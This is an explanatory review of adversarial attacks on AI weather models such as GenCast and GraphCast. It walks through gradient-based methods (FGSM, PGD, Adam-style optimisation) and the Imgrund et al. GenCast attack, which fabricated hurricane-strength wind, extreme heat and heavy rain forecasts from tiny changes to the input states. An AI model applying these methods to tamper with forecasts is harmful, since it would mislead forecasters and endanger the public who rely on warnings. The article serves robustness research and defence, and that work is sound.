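# Adversarial robustness of AI weather forecasting models to small input perturbations

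## How AI weather models make forecasts and what an adversarial perturbation is

An AI weather model is a neural network that takes an estimate of the atmosphere's present state and computes the state some hours later. The best known are GraphCast and GenCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and FourCastNet, whose development NVIDIA led. Their forecasts depend heavily on the starting estimate, and a very small change to it can alter them greatly if someone chooses the change for that purpose. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) computed changes to GenCast's input that raised the wind forecast for a chosen city two days later by 30.7 m/s on average, which is hurricane strength. The unaltered input gave no such storm. For each variable, the standard deviation of the change was at most 0.25% of the standard deviation of the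 error already expected in the input.

Computer scientists call such a change an adversarial perturbation. The term comes from image recognition, where changing pixels by amounts too small to notice can make a neural network misidentify an object.

### From observations to a warning

A forecast starts with measurements from land stations, sea buoys, balloons, aircraft, ships and satellites. Satellites supply nearly 90% of the data. A forecast model needs values for temperature, wind, pressure, humidity and other variables at every point on a regular grid, both at the surface and at many heights, but few measurements fall exactly on those points. The weather state is the full set of these grid values at one moment. The initial condition is the state from which a forecast starts, or two states in a row for some models.

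Data assimilation turns the scattered readings into the full grid. It adjusts a short forecast made a few hours earlier towards the new observations, weighting each according to its likely error. The error in the earlier forecast is called background error. Weather centres have to estimate its size because nobody knows the true state of the atmosphere.

For example, suppose the earlier forecast gives a temperature of 10 °C with a typical error of 1 °C, and a thermometer reads 12 °C with a typical error of 2 °C. Weighting each value by the inverse of its squared error gives (10/1 + 12/4) ÷ (1/1 + 1/4) = 10.4 °C, so the reading raises the estimate by 0.4 °C. Real systems do this for millions of values at once, and a reading in one place also shifts the estimate at neighbouring points.

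The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose forecasts are the usual standard of comparison, repeats the cycle every six hours. Forecasters then study the model's output, and warnings go out to the public. Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, imagine an attacker who interferes at the first step, when data is collected. In their experiments, however, they alter the finished weather state, as Imgrund and colleagues also do. Altering the finished state does not show whether a tampered reading would come through data assimilation in the form the attack requires.

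ECMWF has also applied data assimilation to decades of past observations to produce ERA5, an hourly reconstruction of the global atmosphere on a 0.25-degree grid (about 28 km at the equator). The developers of all four models trained them on ERA5. It contains slightly more information than a forecaster would have at the time. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) note in *GraphCast* that some ERA5 states use observations from up to nine hours after the time they describe, compared with three hours for ECMWF's own high-resolution forecast.

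### Physics-based models and learned models

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into grid cells and numerically solves the equations of fluid motion and heat, using approximate formulas for processes smaller than a cell. An AI model has no such equations. Its developers take pairs of weather states from ERA5 and adjust the network's weights until it predicts the later state from the earlier one with as little error as possible.

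The learned models are fast and accurate. Bi, Xie and colleagues (2023) report in *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks* that Pangu-Weather runs in 1.4 seconds on one graphics processor, while ECMWF's physics-based system needs hours on a supercomputer. Lam and colleagues found that GraphCast was more accurate than ECMWF's high-resolution forecast on 90% of the 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time they checked. Lead time is the interval between the start of a forecast and the moment it describes.

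Most AI weather models replace only the forecast model and still get their initial condition from conventional data assimilation. GenCast, introduced in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024), is one example. ECMWF is experimenting with networks that forecast directly from observations, according to *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026). An attack on one of those networks would have to alter the raw measurements, since there would be no assimilated grid to perturb.

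For an attacker, the most important difference between AI and physics-based weather models is that an AI model's derivatives are easier to compute. Physics-based forecasting has long used derivatives. Tangent linear models compute how a small change in the input affects the forecast, and adjoint models trace a feature of the forecast back to the inputs that influence it, but specialists must derive and maintain the code for both. The software used to train a neural network can already differentiate it, so anyone with the weights and enough computer memory can compute which input values most affect the forecast wind over London two days ahead. Froelich and Engelke (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, observe that scientists trying to understand a storm and attackers trying to falsify one can use the same calculation.

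Weather services have also adopted learned models. ECMWF has its own, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which is a graph network like GraphCast. In 2025, Imgrund and colleagues wrote that ECMWF and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration were preparing to add AI models to their forecasting systems. Mahendran and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that there were no known attacks on systems in daily use.

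### Four designs

*ArchesWeatherGen*, a paper on a more recent model, notes that the designers of these networks mostly borrowed designs from computer vision and adapted them to a spherical atmosphere. All four models make long forecasts autoregressively, feeding each predicted state back in as the input for the next step. A change to the first input therefore passes through every later step.

GraphCast takes two weather states six hours apart and predicts the state six hours ahead. Its grid has 721 × 1,440 points with 227 values at each, so one state holds 235,680,480 numbers and the full input holds twice that. An encoder gathers the grid values onto a coarser mesh of 40,962 nodes spread evenly over the globe. Sixteen layers then pass information along the edges of the mesh, some short and some thousands of kilometres long, so distant regions can influence each other within a few layers.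 A decoder converts the result into a change at each grid point, which the model adds to the latest state. Repeating this process 40 times gives a ten-day forecast.

Pangu-Weather needs only one state, on the same grid but with 69 values per point, or about 72 million numbers. It is a transformer, a network that combines information from different pieces of its input, using weights it computes from their content. The model first cuts the atmosphere into small blocks, four grid points on a side and two pressure levels deep, and arranges them in a three-dimensional array, so that it treats height as a dimension, like latitude and longitude. The system has four networks, with steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. For any lead time, it uses the largest steps that fit, because fewer steps give errors fewer chances to build up. In an example from Bi and colleagues, a 56-hour forecast takes two 24-hour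 steps, one 6-hour step and two 1-hour steps.

*FourCastNet* (Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues, 2022) has the smallest input of the group, with 20 variables on a grid of 720 × 1,440 points, or about 21 million numbers. It forecasts in six-hour steps. The network cuts the map into small square patches and turns each into a list of numbers. A Fourier transform rewrites the whole map as a sum of waves, the network applies learned weights to the waves and suppresses the weak ones, and the inverse transform turns the result back into a map. Since each wave spans the globe, every patch can affect every other patch within one layer.

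GenCast produces a range of possible futures, while the other three models each produce one. Its input is two states twelve hours apart, each an array of 84 × 720 × 1,440 values, or roughly 174 million numbers in all. GenCast is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it in 20 stages into a plausible state twelve hours ahead, using the two input states as a guide. One forecast step takes 39 passes through the network, and a 15-day forecast takes 30 steps. Fresh noise gives a different forecast from the same input, and a set of such forecasts forms an ensemble, whose spread indicates how uncertain the outlook is. This makes GenCast harder to attack, because the perturbation has to work whatever noise the model draws, and differentiating through so many passes takes more computing than is practical. Imgrund and colleagues used an approximation to get around the second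 problem, and they attacked a coarser version of GenCast, with one-degree spacing, 65,160 grid points and a little over five million values per state.

### The attacker's problem, written out

Write X for the initial condition, g for the model and g(X) for its forecast. The attacker adds a perturbation δ of the same shape as X, and a perturbation budget ε limits its size. Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025), in *FABLE*, distinguish attacks by their aim. An untargeted attack only tries to push the forecast away from what it would have been:

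δ* = arg max L( g(X + δ), g(X) ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A targeted attack tries to bring it close to a result Y′ that the attacker has chosen:

δ* = arg min L( g(X + δ), Y′ ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The loss L measures how far apart two forecasts are as a single number, such as their mean squared difference. Deng and colleagues also mention semi-targeted attacks, which steer the forecast into a range of values instead of to one value.

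To solve either problem efficiently, the attacker uses the gradient, which is the set of derivatives of the loss with respect to every input value. How the attacker obtains it depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture and weights and computes the gradient directly. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs, so they must estimate the gradient by trial or compute it on a different model and hope that the perturbation transfers. White-box access is a fairly realistic assumption for AI weather models, more so than in many other fields, because the weights of GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet and several other models are public.

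### Three ways to compute a perturbation

A toy model with two inputs is enough to show the usual methods. Let a and b be two input values, each measured in its own standard deviations from normal, and let the forecast wind speed in m/s be

y = 10 + 4a − 3b − 30b²

The unaltered input is a = b = 0, which gives 10 m/s. The attacker wants the model to forecast more wind and can change each input by at most 0.1. The derivative of y is 4 with respect to a and −3 − 60b with respect to b. At the unaltered input the gradient is therefore (4, −3), so the attacker would raise a and lower b.

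The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced for image classifiers in 2014, computes the gradient once, keeps only its signs, and moves every input value by its full allowance in the direction of its sign. It ignores the gradient's sizes because each value has a separate allowance, and if the model were linear, using every allowance in full would have the largest effect. Here FGSM sets a = 0.1 and b = −0.1, and the wind rises to 10.4 m/s. But the model is nonlinear, and the change to b has no net effect because its gain of 0.3 and its loss of 0.3 cancel.

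Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and looks again after each. With a step of 0.05, the first move leads to a = 0.05 and b = −0.05, where y is 10.275. The new gradient is (4, 0), so b stays where it is and a goes on to 0.10, which gives 10.475 m/s. A third step would carry a to 0.15, outside the budget, and the projection puts it back at 0.10. That is the best result the budget allows in this example. The price is one gradient calculation per step, and for a multi-day forecast each of those means differentiating through every step of the model. (An untargeted attack with a squared loss has a further wrinkle. At δ = 0 its gradient is exactly zero, since the two forecasts are identical, and the attacker has to begin from a little random noise.)

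Many attacks use Adam, an optimiser that developers commonly use to train neural networks. For each input value, Adam keeps a running average of past gradients and another of their squares, and it divides the first by the square root of the second to set the step. Input values with weak but steady gradients then move about as fast as those with strong ones. In the toy model, with Adam's usual settings and a step size of 0.05, the first step matches that of PGD. At the second step, the gradient for b is zero, but the average still includes the earlier −3 and moves b to about −0.084, past its best value. The gradient there has the opposite sign, and later steps bring b back. Averaging is a drawback in this two-dimensional example, but it helps when the gradient is noisy, as it is for GenCast. Adam does not keep the perturbation within a budget, so the attacker must add a projection or a penalty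 for size. Imgrund and colleagues combine parts of both methods, using a running average of gradients, steps that shrink over 50 iterations, and a projection after each step.

### No label to flip

We can't tell whether getting 10.475 m/s instead of 10 m/s counts as a successful attack without knowing the attacker's goal. Success is easier to judge for an image classifier because its output is a label. Arif and colleagues write the usual goal as finding the smallest δ for which the classifier returns the attacker's label. A weather model returns millions of continuous numbers, nearly any perturbation changes all of them slightly, and no boundary marks the point where a forecast becomes wrong. The attacker therefore has to specify a region, a variable, a time and a size of change.

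Imgrund and colleagues build this into the loss. In one of their examples, the region is every grid point between 51° and 52° north and between 1° west and 1° east, which covers London and its surroundings, and the loss is the negative of the lowest wind speed among those points. Minimising this loss raises the wind speed at the calmest point, and every other point must be at least as windy. If they had used the highest wind speed instead, a single windy grid point would have been enough. Their threshold for success was the 99th percentile of departures from the normal value for the place and date.

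Other researchers define the goal differently. Arif and colleagues set a complete weather state as the target and minimise the squared distance to it. In one test, they pull a 24-hour forecast towards the conditions at hour 120. Deng and colleagues prescribe new values at selected points and times, aim to keep the forecast unchanged elsewhere, and report the two errors separately. A success figure from one of these papers is therefore a poor guide to how the attack would score in another.

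### Budgets

The same caution applies to the size of the perturbation, which can be limited in several ways. The simplest way is to cap the largest change to any single value (the ℓ∞ norm). Another is to cap the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation (the ℓ2 norm), or the closely related mean square, which is the squared length divided by the number of values. Imgrund and colleagues instead cap the standard deviation of the perturbation over the globe, separately for each variable, and require its mean to be zero. To enforce this, they subtract the mean and, if the standard deviation is too large, scale the whole pattern down.

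These limits allow different results even when they are set to the same number. In the toy model, the attacker can reach at most 10.48 m/s if 0.1 limits the largest change, 10.44 m/s if it limits the Euclidean length, and 10.62 m/s if it limits the root mean square. The gap is small with two inputs but can be enormous with millions, because a limit on an average lets the attacker concentrate nearly all of the change in one place. On a grid of 65,160 points, a perturbation that is almost zero everywhere except at one point can reach about 255 times the permitted standard deviation there (255 is roughly the square root of 65,160). A limit of the same size on the largest change would rule that out.

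The unit used to measure a perturbation matters as much as the norm. Developers usually normalise each variable by its standard deviation across the training data. For temperature near the ground, which ranges from polar winter to desert summer, a tenth of that standard deviation is roughly two degrees, whereas a tenth of the standard deviation of the background error is a small fraction of a degree.

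## Why a chosen perturbation changes a forecast more than a random one

Random noise raises some of a model's millions of inputs and lowers others, so most of the effects on the forecast cancel. A perturbation that follows the gradient makes the effects add up.

### The linear estimate

Let J be one number taken from the forecast, such as the wind speed over London two days ahead, and let sₖ be the derivative of J with respect to the kth of n input values. For a small enough perturbation δ, the change in J is roughly the gradient times the perturbation:

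ΔJ ≈ s₁δ₁ + s₂δ₂ + … + sₙδₙ = s·δ

Suppose the budget fixes the root mean square of δ at r, so its Euclidean length is r√n. If the δₖ are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation r, the change in J has mean zero and variance r²(s₁² + … + sₙ²). A typical change is therefore r‖s‖, where ‖s‖ is the length of the gradient. The attacker gets the largest change by pointing δ in the same direction as s. Then s·δ equals the product of the two lengths, r√n‖s‖, which is √n times the typical random change.

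A weather state on a one-degree grid holds about 5 million values, and the square root of 5 million is about 2,200. If random noise typically shifted the London wind by 0.001 m/s, a perturbation of the same size along the gradient would shift it by about 2,200 times as much, or 2.2 m/s. The factor is larger for models that start from two states, because they have more inputs. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) adjusts 10.8 million inputs to the one-degree GraphCast, which gives a factor of about 3,300. The derivation does not assume a neural network, so the same factor applies to a physics-based model with the same number of inputs.

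A limit ε on the largest change gives a different ratio. The attacker's best choice is then the FGSM perturbation, which changes J by ε(|s₁| + … + |sₙ|). Random signs typically give ε‖s‖. The ratio is

(|s₁| + … + |sₙ|) / ‖s‖

and it reaches √n only if every input matters equally. If the derivatives follow a bell curve centred on zero, it is √(2n/π), or about 1,800 for 5 million inputs. If only 1% of the inputs matter, all equally, it is about 220.

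Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a similar result for networks that assign labels. If the boundary between labels is not too curved, random noise must be about √n times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the label. They also showed that an attacker confined to a random 1% of the input's dimensions needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as the smallest one. In the linear weather example, that attacker would still have over 200 times the effect of random noise.

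The factor of 2,200 overstates the attacker's advantage because it assumes noise that is independent at every grid point. Real errors in an initial condition often extend over hundreds of kilometres, and fewer of their effects cancel where the gradient is also smooth over such distances. If the errors and the gradient were both uniform within blocks of 100 values, the factor would drop to about 220.

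*What Is an Adjoint Model?* (Errico, 1997) gives an example from a physics-based forecast of a rapidly deepening cyclone. Errico changed the low-level humidity by 1 gram per kilogram across an area 2,000 km square, raising or lowering it at each point to match the sign of the gradient. This increased the average vorticity (rate of spin) around the cyclone by 12%. Adding the same amount of moisture at every point had one-seventh of the effect.

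### Where linearity fails

Errico's linear estimate of the humidity effect was 17% too high, which is good for a large perturbation acting through clouds and rain. Linear estimates eventually become inaccurate because they leave out terms that depend on the square and higher powers of the perturbation, and the perturbation grows as the forecast runs. An error that doubles every two days is 32 times as large after ten. The linear formula also puts no limit on this growth, although two forecasts can't differ by much more than the weather on two unrelated days does. Vonich and Hakim (2024), in *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis*, put the useful range of the traditional linear method at less than about five days.

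An attacker can partly overcome this by recomputing the gradient after every small step, as projected gradient descent (PGD) does. The search then accounts for how the model's response changes as the perturbation changes, although it may stop at a perturbation that is more effective than similar ones but not the most effective overall.

### Adjoint models and backpropagation

The adjoint models of physics-based forecasting produce the same kind of gradient. Let M be the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, so that g(X + δ) − g(X) ≈ Mδ. For a one-degree state, M would have about 25 trillion entries, and nobody writes it out. A tangent linear model computes the product Mδ for a given δ. An adjoint model multiplies by the transpose of M instead, which turns the gradient of J with respect to the forecast Y into its gradient with respect to the initial condition X:

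∇ₓJ = Mᵀ ∇ᵧJ

A forecast runs in steps, so M is a product of one matrix per step. Transposing a product reverses its order, so the adjoint calculation starts at the end of the forecast and works back to the beginning. Testing the inputs one at a time would take 5 million forecasts. One adjoint run gives all 5 million derivatives of J, and in Errico's model it takes about as much computation as one forecast.

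Backpropagation is the same calculation. Developers use it to find derivatives with respect to a network's weights, but it can also find derivatives with respect to the inputs while the weights stay fixed. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025), a study of a network that forecasts directly from observations, explains that the "Jacobian-vector product" in machine-learning software is the tangent linear model, and the "vector-Jacobian product" gives the adjoint's sensitivities. In *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024) found that these two products agreed to 15 digits for GraphCast. This shows that the software differentiates the network correctly, but not that the atmosphere has the same derivatives.

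Forecasters use adjoints to fit initial conditions to observations and to decide where an extra measurement would help most. To find out whether a reasonable correction to the initial condition could explain a forecast error, Errico also derived the smallest change to the initial condition that produces a chosen change in J. In the linear approximation, the change to input k is δₖ = λsₖ/wₖ, where wₖ is the weight of input k in the measure of the change's size and λ scales the whole change.

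### Singular vectors

An adjoint run requires a choice of J. Singular vectors show which initial perturbations grow most over a set period, wherever in the forecast the growth happens. The growth factor is the final size divided by the initial size:

σ = ‖Mδ‖ / ‖δ‖ = √( δᵀMᵀMδ / δᵀδ )

The leading singular vector is the δ that makes σ largest. It is the eigenvector of MᵀM with the largest eigenvalue. Each later singular vector grows most among the perturbations orthogonal to all the earlier ones.

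Suppose one step of a two-variable model adds twice the second variable to the first and leaves the second unchanged. No perturbation in this model grows while keeping its direction. But the perturbation (0.38, 0.92) becomes (2.2, 0.92), which is 2.4 times as long, while the root-mean-square growth over all directions is 1.7. The gap can be much wider in a model of the atmosphere. Winkler and Denhard (2025) explain in *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* that random noise may not grow at first. Outside regions of convection, it has to organise into larger patterns, which may take days. For this reason, ECMWF uses singular vectors to generate starting states for its ensemble.

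In an untargeted attack with a squared loss, repeated gradient steps also turn almost any starting noise towards the leading singular vector, because for small δ the loss is proportional to ‖Mδ‖² and its gradient is proportional to MᵀMδ.

Meteorologists call the nonlinear version a conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation. It is the δ that maximises ‖g(X + δ) − g(X)‖ within a limit on its size, which is the same as the untargeted attack. According to *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (Pu, Mu and colleagues, 2026), Mu and colleagues proposed this perturbation in 2003, eleven years before FGSM.

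### Real instability or an artefact of the network

Even a model without flaws can respond strongly to a small chosen perturbation, because the atmosphere is chaotic and small differences between two states can grow until the weather is completely different. An accurate model has to reproduce that growth, so if a slight change over the Atlantic really would produce a storm over London, the model should forecast the storm. But a network could also respond strongly because it learned something false, and then the forecast storm would be an artefact. Better training might remove such artefacts, but it should preserve real instabilities, which all good models share, including physics-based ones.

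A model can forecast accurately and still respond wrongly to small changes in its input, because a function can have nearly correct values and badly wrong derivatives. For example, y = x + 0.001 sin(10,000x) stays within 0.001 of y = x, but its slope ranges from −9 to 11. The error does little harm in this function of one input, but a network with millions of inputs may have much larger errors in directions that its training data doesn't cover, and these would not show up in its scores on ordinary weather.

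*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Lorenz-63, a set of three equations that is the standard example of chaos. The network's forecasts explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data, but its derivatives could differ most from those of the equations where its forecasts were best.

### Tests that could separate them

The easiest test of whether a perturbation exploits a real instability is to compute it on one AI model and run it through another. If the effect disappears, it probably depended on the first network, although differences in grid, time step or number of input states can also weaken it. If the effect survives, as it partly does from GraphCast to Pangu-Weather, the perturbation may exploit a real instability or an error that both models share. Vonich and Hakim (2026) warn that agreement between models doesn't rule out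 common errors or biases inherited from ERA5. Adversarial perturbations also often transfer between image classifiers, where there is no chaotic system to explain the transfer.

*Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) found that two networks, Aurora and SFNO, tended to remove white noise from their input, while the same kind of noise severely disturbed the forecasts of GraphCast and AIFS. The atmosphere can't respond in both ways, so at least one pair of models responds to this noise unrealistically.

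Running the perturbed state in a physics-based model is a stronger test, because such a model did not learn its behaviour from ERA5. Pu and colleagues used the AI model FuXi to find the perturbations that most altered five-day forecasts of 12 tropical cyclones, and added them to the starting state of WRF, a physics-based regional model. In both models, these perturbations grew more than random noise or patterns taken from FuXi's 36-hour forecast errors. For Typhoon Chanthu, the perturbation moved the storm's forecast position on day five by more than 1,400 km in both models.

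This is good evidence that AI gradients can find real instabilities. However, Pu and colleagues removed features smaller than about 200 km from the gradient during the search, so we can learn little from their result about the finer patterns an unrestricted attacker might use. WRF also has errors, so a perturbation that failed in WRF might still work in the atmosphere.

*Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity* (Doyle and Lloveras, 2026) also compares gradients directly. It reports correlations of 0.7 or more between AI and physics-based sensitivities in over 100 cases, for forecasts of about 48 hours. At a correlation of 0.7, the two patterns share about half their variance, and an attacker could exploit the other half. Tian and colleagues found what may be part of this difference. Six hours after a change to the wind at a single point, GraphCast's linear response still had a strong spike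 at that point, while the physics-based model's did not.

The shape of a perturbation can help show whether the forecast's response is physical or an artefact of the model. Outside the tropics, large-scale winds blow nearly along the lines of equal pressure, and the atmosphere sheds departures from this balance as waves, mostly within hours. Fast-growing perturbations in physics-based models tend to tilt against the change of wind with height, and Doyle and Lloveras found the same tilt in GraphCast's sensitivities. Grid-scale noise with winds unrelated to the pressure field looks more like an artefact. A simple check is to filter out the small scales and run the forecast again. If the effect vanishes, it depended on detail that the model may not represent properly, though thunderstorms are a real source of small-scale instability. An effect that remains could still be an artefact, because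 a network can respond wrongly to a smooth and balanced pattern.

Growth rates are useful mainly for identifying unrealistic responses to a perturbation. A 0.01 m/s perturbation that became a 20 m/s error in two days would have doubled about 11 times, or once every 4.4 hours. Large-scale forecast errors usually take a day or more to double, so growth that fast on a coarse grid would be suspicious. But a perturbation chosen to grow quickly should be compared with the fastest growth in a physics-based model, not with average errors, over the same period and with size measured in the same way. Even if the rates match, the growth could be in the wrong place. An AI model can also amplify errors too little. Winkler and Denhard cite earlier work in which Pangu-Weather failed to amplify very small errors as a physics-based model does.

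### What robustness should mean

Because the atmosphere is chaotic, a weather forecast should not be required to stay nearly constant for every initial condition within a small ball around the original. That requirement would be the equivalent of the usual ideal for an image classifier, which Fawzi and colleagues state as the label not changing under a sufficiently small perturbation.

Suppose the atmosphere would carry two initial conditions inside the ball to states a distance D apart. If the model's two forecasts differ by at most η, at least one of them must be wrong by at least (D − η)/2. For example, if the real winds differ by 10 m/s and the forecasts differ by 1 m/s, at least one forecast is wrong by at least 4.5 m/s. A model can therefore pass the usual robustness test by blurring away storms it should predict, and adversarial training may make this more likely.

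A more suitable standard is that the model should be no more sensitive than the atmosphere itself. Writing T(X) for the state that the atmosphere would really reach from X, this requires

‖g(X + δ) − g(X)‖ ≤ ‖T(X + δ) − T(X)‖ + η

for every δ within the budget, where η is a small tolerance. The condition limits only the size of the response. A model could satisfy it by moving the wrong storm, or by not responding at all, so it has to accompany a test of accuracy. A stricter version would require the two differences to match in pattern as well as size. For GenCast, the comparison would have to be between whole ensembles.

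Nobody can run the atmosphere twice from slightly different states, so a physics-based model has to stand in for T. Researchers cannot check every δ, but they can check the worst ones that an attack on the AI model finds. A model that passes this check would still not be safe from attack, because someone able to alter the initial condition could trigger a real instability. The model would then correctly compute the consequences of a false starting state.

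## The attack experiments on GenCast

Imgrund and colleagues describe their attack on GenCast as the first on an AI weather model. Earlier attacks targeted wind and solar power forecasts and required access to a finished weather forecast or to past records of power generation. The GenCast attack alters only the two weather states that the model starts from. The researchers presented the work in October 2025 at ACM CCS, a computer security conference, where it won a Distinguished Paper Award, according to BIFOLD, their research institute in Berlin. They have begun discussing the weakness with GenCast's developers.

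### Why GenCast resists ordinary gradients

Backpropagating through a two-day GenCast forecast is impractical because it requires storing the intermediate results of all 156 passes through the network (four 12-hour steps of 39 passes each). GenCast's developers avoided the same problem in training by adding a random amount of noise to the true next state and having the network learn to remove it in a single pass, so they never had to train on the whole denoising process.

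Attackers of other diffusion models have copied this shortcut. They pick one noise level at random, let the network denoise from there in a single step, and differentiate through that step. Imgrund and colleagues found this too erratic for weather forecasts, because the effect of a perturbation depends on the noise level as well as the random draw. At a low noise level, the network makes only small corrections to its draft of the next state, so changing the input states has little effect. At a high level, the draft contains almost no information, so the result comes almost entirely from the input states. The gradient can therefore be close to zero at one iteration and very large at the next.

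The attack divides the range of noise levels into n intervals, draws one level from each, and denoises from the highest to the lowest. The experiments used n = 2. For each 12-hour step, the attack starts from random noise at a level from the upper half of the range, denoises it to a level from the lower half, and then denoises the result to zero. This gives a rough forecast, which becomes an input to the next step. A two-day forecast takes eight denoising operations, which is few enough to differentiate through.

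The attack draws new levels and new noise at each of its 50 iterations, so the final perturbation doesn't depend on a single draw. Imgrund and colleagues used the rough forecast only to find the perturbation, and measured its effect with an ensemble of GenCast forecasts.

### From a goal to a perturbation

The attack changes both input states, Xᵗ and the state 12 hours earlier, Xᵗ⁻¹. It looks for the perturbations that minimise

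A( f(Xᵗ + δᵗ, Xᵗ⁻¹ + δᵗ⁻¹, j, n) ), subject to μᵥ = 0 and σᵥ ≤ ε for every variable v

Here f is the rough forecast, j is the number of 12-hour steps, n is the number of noise levels, and μᵥ and σᵥ are the mean and standard deviation of the perturbation over the grid. The mean is zero because the attacker is assumed to influence only a small part of the data, and so cannot warm the whole planet at once.

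The loss A combines a function that selects grid points with one that turns the forecast values at those points into a single number. The attacker can switch from raising the wind over London to removing the rain over Bangladesh by replacing only these two functions. In the main experiments, the target was a single grid point.

A projection enforces the limits:

Π_ε(δ) = (δ − μᵥ) · min(ε, σᵥ) / σᵥ

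If a perturbation has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and ε is 0.1, the projection subtracts the mean everywhere and multiplies the result by 0.2.

At iteration i, the attack computes the gradient gᵢ, limits its standard deviation to 1 with the same kind of projection, and adds it to a running average:

mᵢ = β mᵢ₋₁ + (1 − β) Π₁(gᵢ)

The constant β sets how slowly old gradients fade. The attack then moves the perturbation against mᵢ and projects it back within the limits. The step size follows half a cosine wave over the N = 50 iterations:

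α′ᵢ = ε/N + ½(2ε − ε/N)(1 + cos((i − 1)π/N))

It falls from 2ε at the start to about 0.02ε at the end. The first step can therefore carry the perturbation straight to its limit, and later steps mostly rearrange the pattern. (The running average starts at zero and is too small at first, so the algorithm enlarges the step to compensate. The printed formula divides by (1 − β)ⁱ, which would make later steps enormous. It is presumably a misprint for 1 − βⁱ, the correction that Adam uses.)

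### The test

Imgrund and colleagues attacked the one-degree version of GenCast, using ERA5 states from 2022 as input. They randomly chose 100 locations from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres and a target time for each. They altered the input states from two days before that time to raise the forecast wind speed, temperature or 12-hour rainfall. The noise budget ranged from 0.02% to 0.25% of the background error. They tested 1,500 combinations of location, variable and noise budget on four NVIDIA A40 GPUs.

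For each attack, they took the median change across an ensemble of five forecasts. A single outlying forecast could not make an attack succeed, because the median reaches a given value only if at least three of the five forecasts do.

They set a high threshold for extreme weather. For every place and day of the year, they computed the normal value from ERA5. They then found the largest departure from normal in each year, took the 99th percentile of these yearly maxima, and averaged it over all grid points. The paper also describes the threshold as the top 1% of measurements, but such measurements occur several times a year, whereas a yearly maximum in the top 1% occurs about once a century. The averaging also gives every place the same threshold, although a departure that is unremarkable in a Siberian winter would be unheard of near the equator.

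### Fabricated storms, heat and rain

On average, the attack reached the threshold at a noise level of about 0.08% for wind and temperature, and below 0.05% for rain. At 0.25%, it raised wind speed by 30.7 m/s, temperature by 24.6 °C and 12-hour rainfall by 221 mm.

Adding the average temperature increase to Ho Chi Minh City's average of about 28 °C would give a forecast above 52 °C, but the highest temperature ever measured in Vietnam is about 44 °C. The real atmosphere could not get that hot in two days from a starting state so close to the true one, so at least part of the response at the full perturbation budget is probably an artefact of the network. The smaller changes near the threshold might still come from real instabilities. Imgrund and colleagues did not run the altered states in a physics-based model, which could have distinguished real instabilities from network artefacts.

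The rainfall results need separate caution because rainfall was the easiest variable to falsify and GenCast's training data are least reliable for it. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) left rainfall out of the main results in *GenCast*, an early version of the paper that introduced the model, because they lacked confidence in ERA5's rainfall values. A network that learned rainfall from doubtful data may well respond oddly to small changes. The amounts are also very large for such a coarse grid. Near the equator, a one-degree cell covers about 12,000 square kilometres, so 221 mm over that area is about 2.7 cubic kilometres of water in half a day.

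An extreme value in a forecast is also not necessarily part of a believable storm. The loss rewarded a high value at one grid point, and the paper does not report whether the surrounding pressure and wind fields looked like those of a hurricane. If they did not, a forecaster might distrust the extreme value.

### Which parts of the attack matter

For comparison, Imgrund and colleagues adapted two earlier attacks on diffusion models. AdvDM (2023) protects paintings from imitation by image generators, and DP-Attacker (2024) disrupts models that control robots. DP-Attacker is closer to weather forecasting because robot-control models also produce a sequence of steps. Both attacks use the single-level shortcut.

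Neither method reached the extreme threshold for wind or rain within the budget, though DP-Attacker reached it for temperature. The new attack did better at every budget, by a margin that grew with the budget.

The researchers also tested simplified versions of their attack on 200 of the 1,500 combinations. One version replaced the sequence of noise levels with the single-level shortcut, and another dropped the running average and the shrinking steps. The table shows how much each version changed the forecast, as a share of the change from the full attack.

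| Version of the attack | Wind speed | Temperature | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Without running average and shrinking steps | 89.3% | 93.1% | 54.4% |
| Without the sequence of noise levels | 59.3% | 71.6% | 33.9% |
| Without either | 56.0% | 62.9% | 18.4% |

The sequence of noise levels contributes most to the attack's effect. But the crudest version still has more than half the full method's effect on wind and temperature, so GenCast's sensitivity to these attacks does not depend on a clever algorithm. The full method has more than five times the effect of the crudest version only for rain.

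The paper does not test random noise of the same size. Its comparison with AdvDM and DP-Attacker shows that the new attack works better than the older ones, but not how much better any of them works than random noise.

### Latitude

Places far from the equator needed somewhat more noise to reach the threshold. The trend was statistically significant but modest, and even the most resistant places needed less than 0.25% on average. Imgrund and colleagues suspect that the grid causes the trend. Lines of longitude converge towards the poles, so a regular latitude-longitude grid has more points per unit area there. At 60° north, a given area holds twice as many points as at the equator. A perturbation that changes the same area by the same amount therefore has twice the squared length there and uses about 1.4 times as much of the budget.

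They suggest storing the states on an evenly spaced mesh, like the one GenCast already uses internally, but add that this would not remove the vulnerability.

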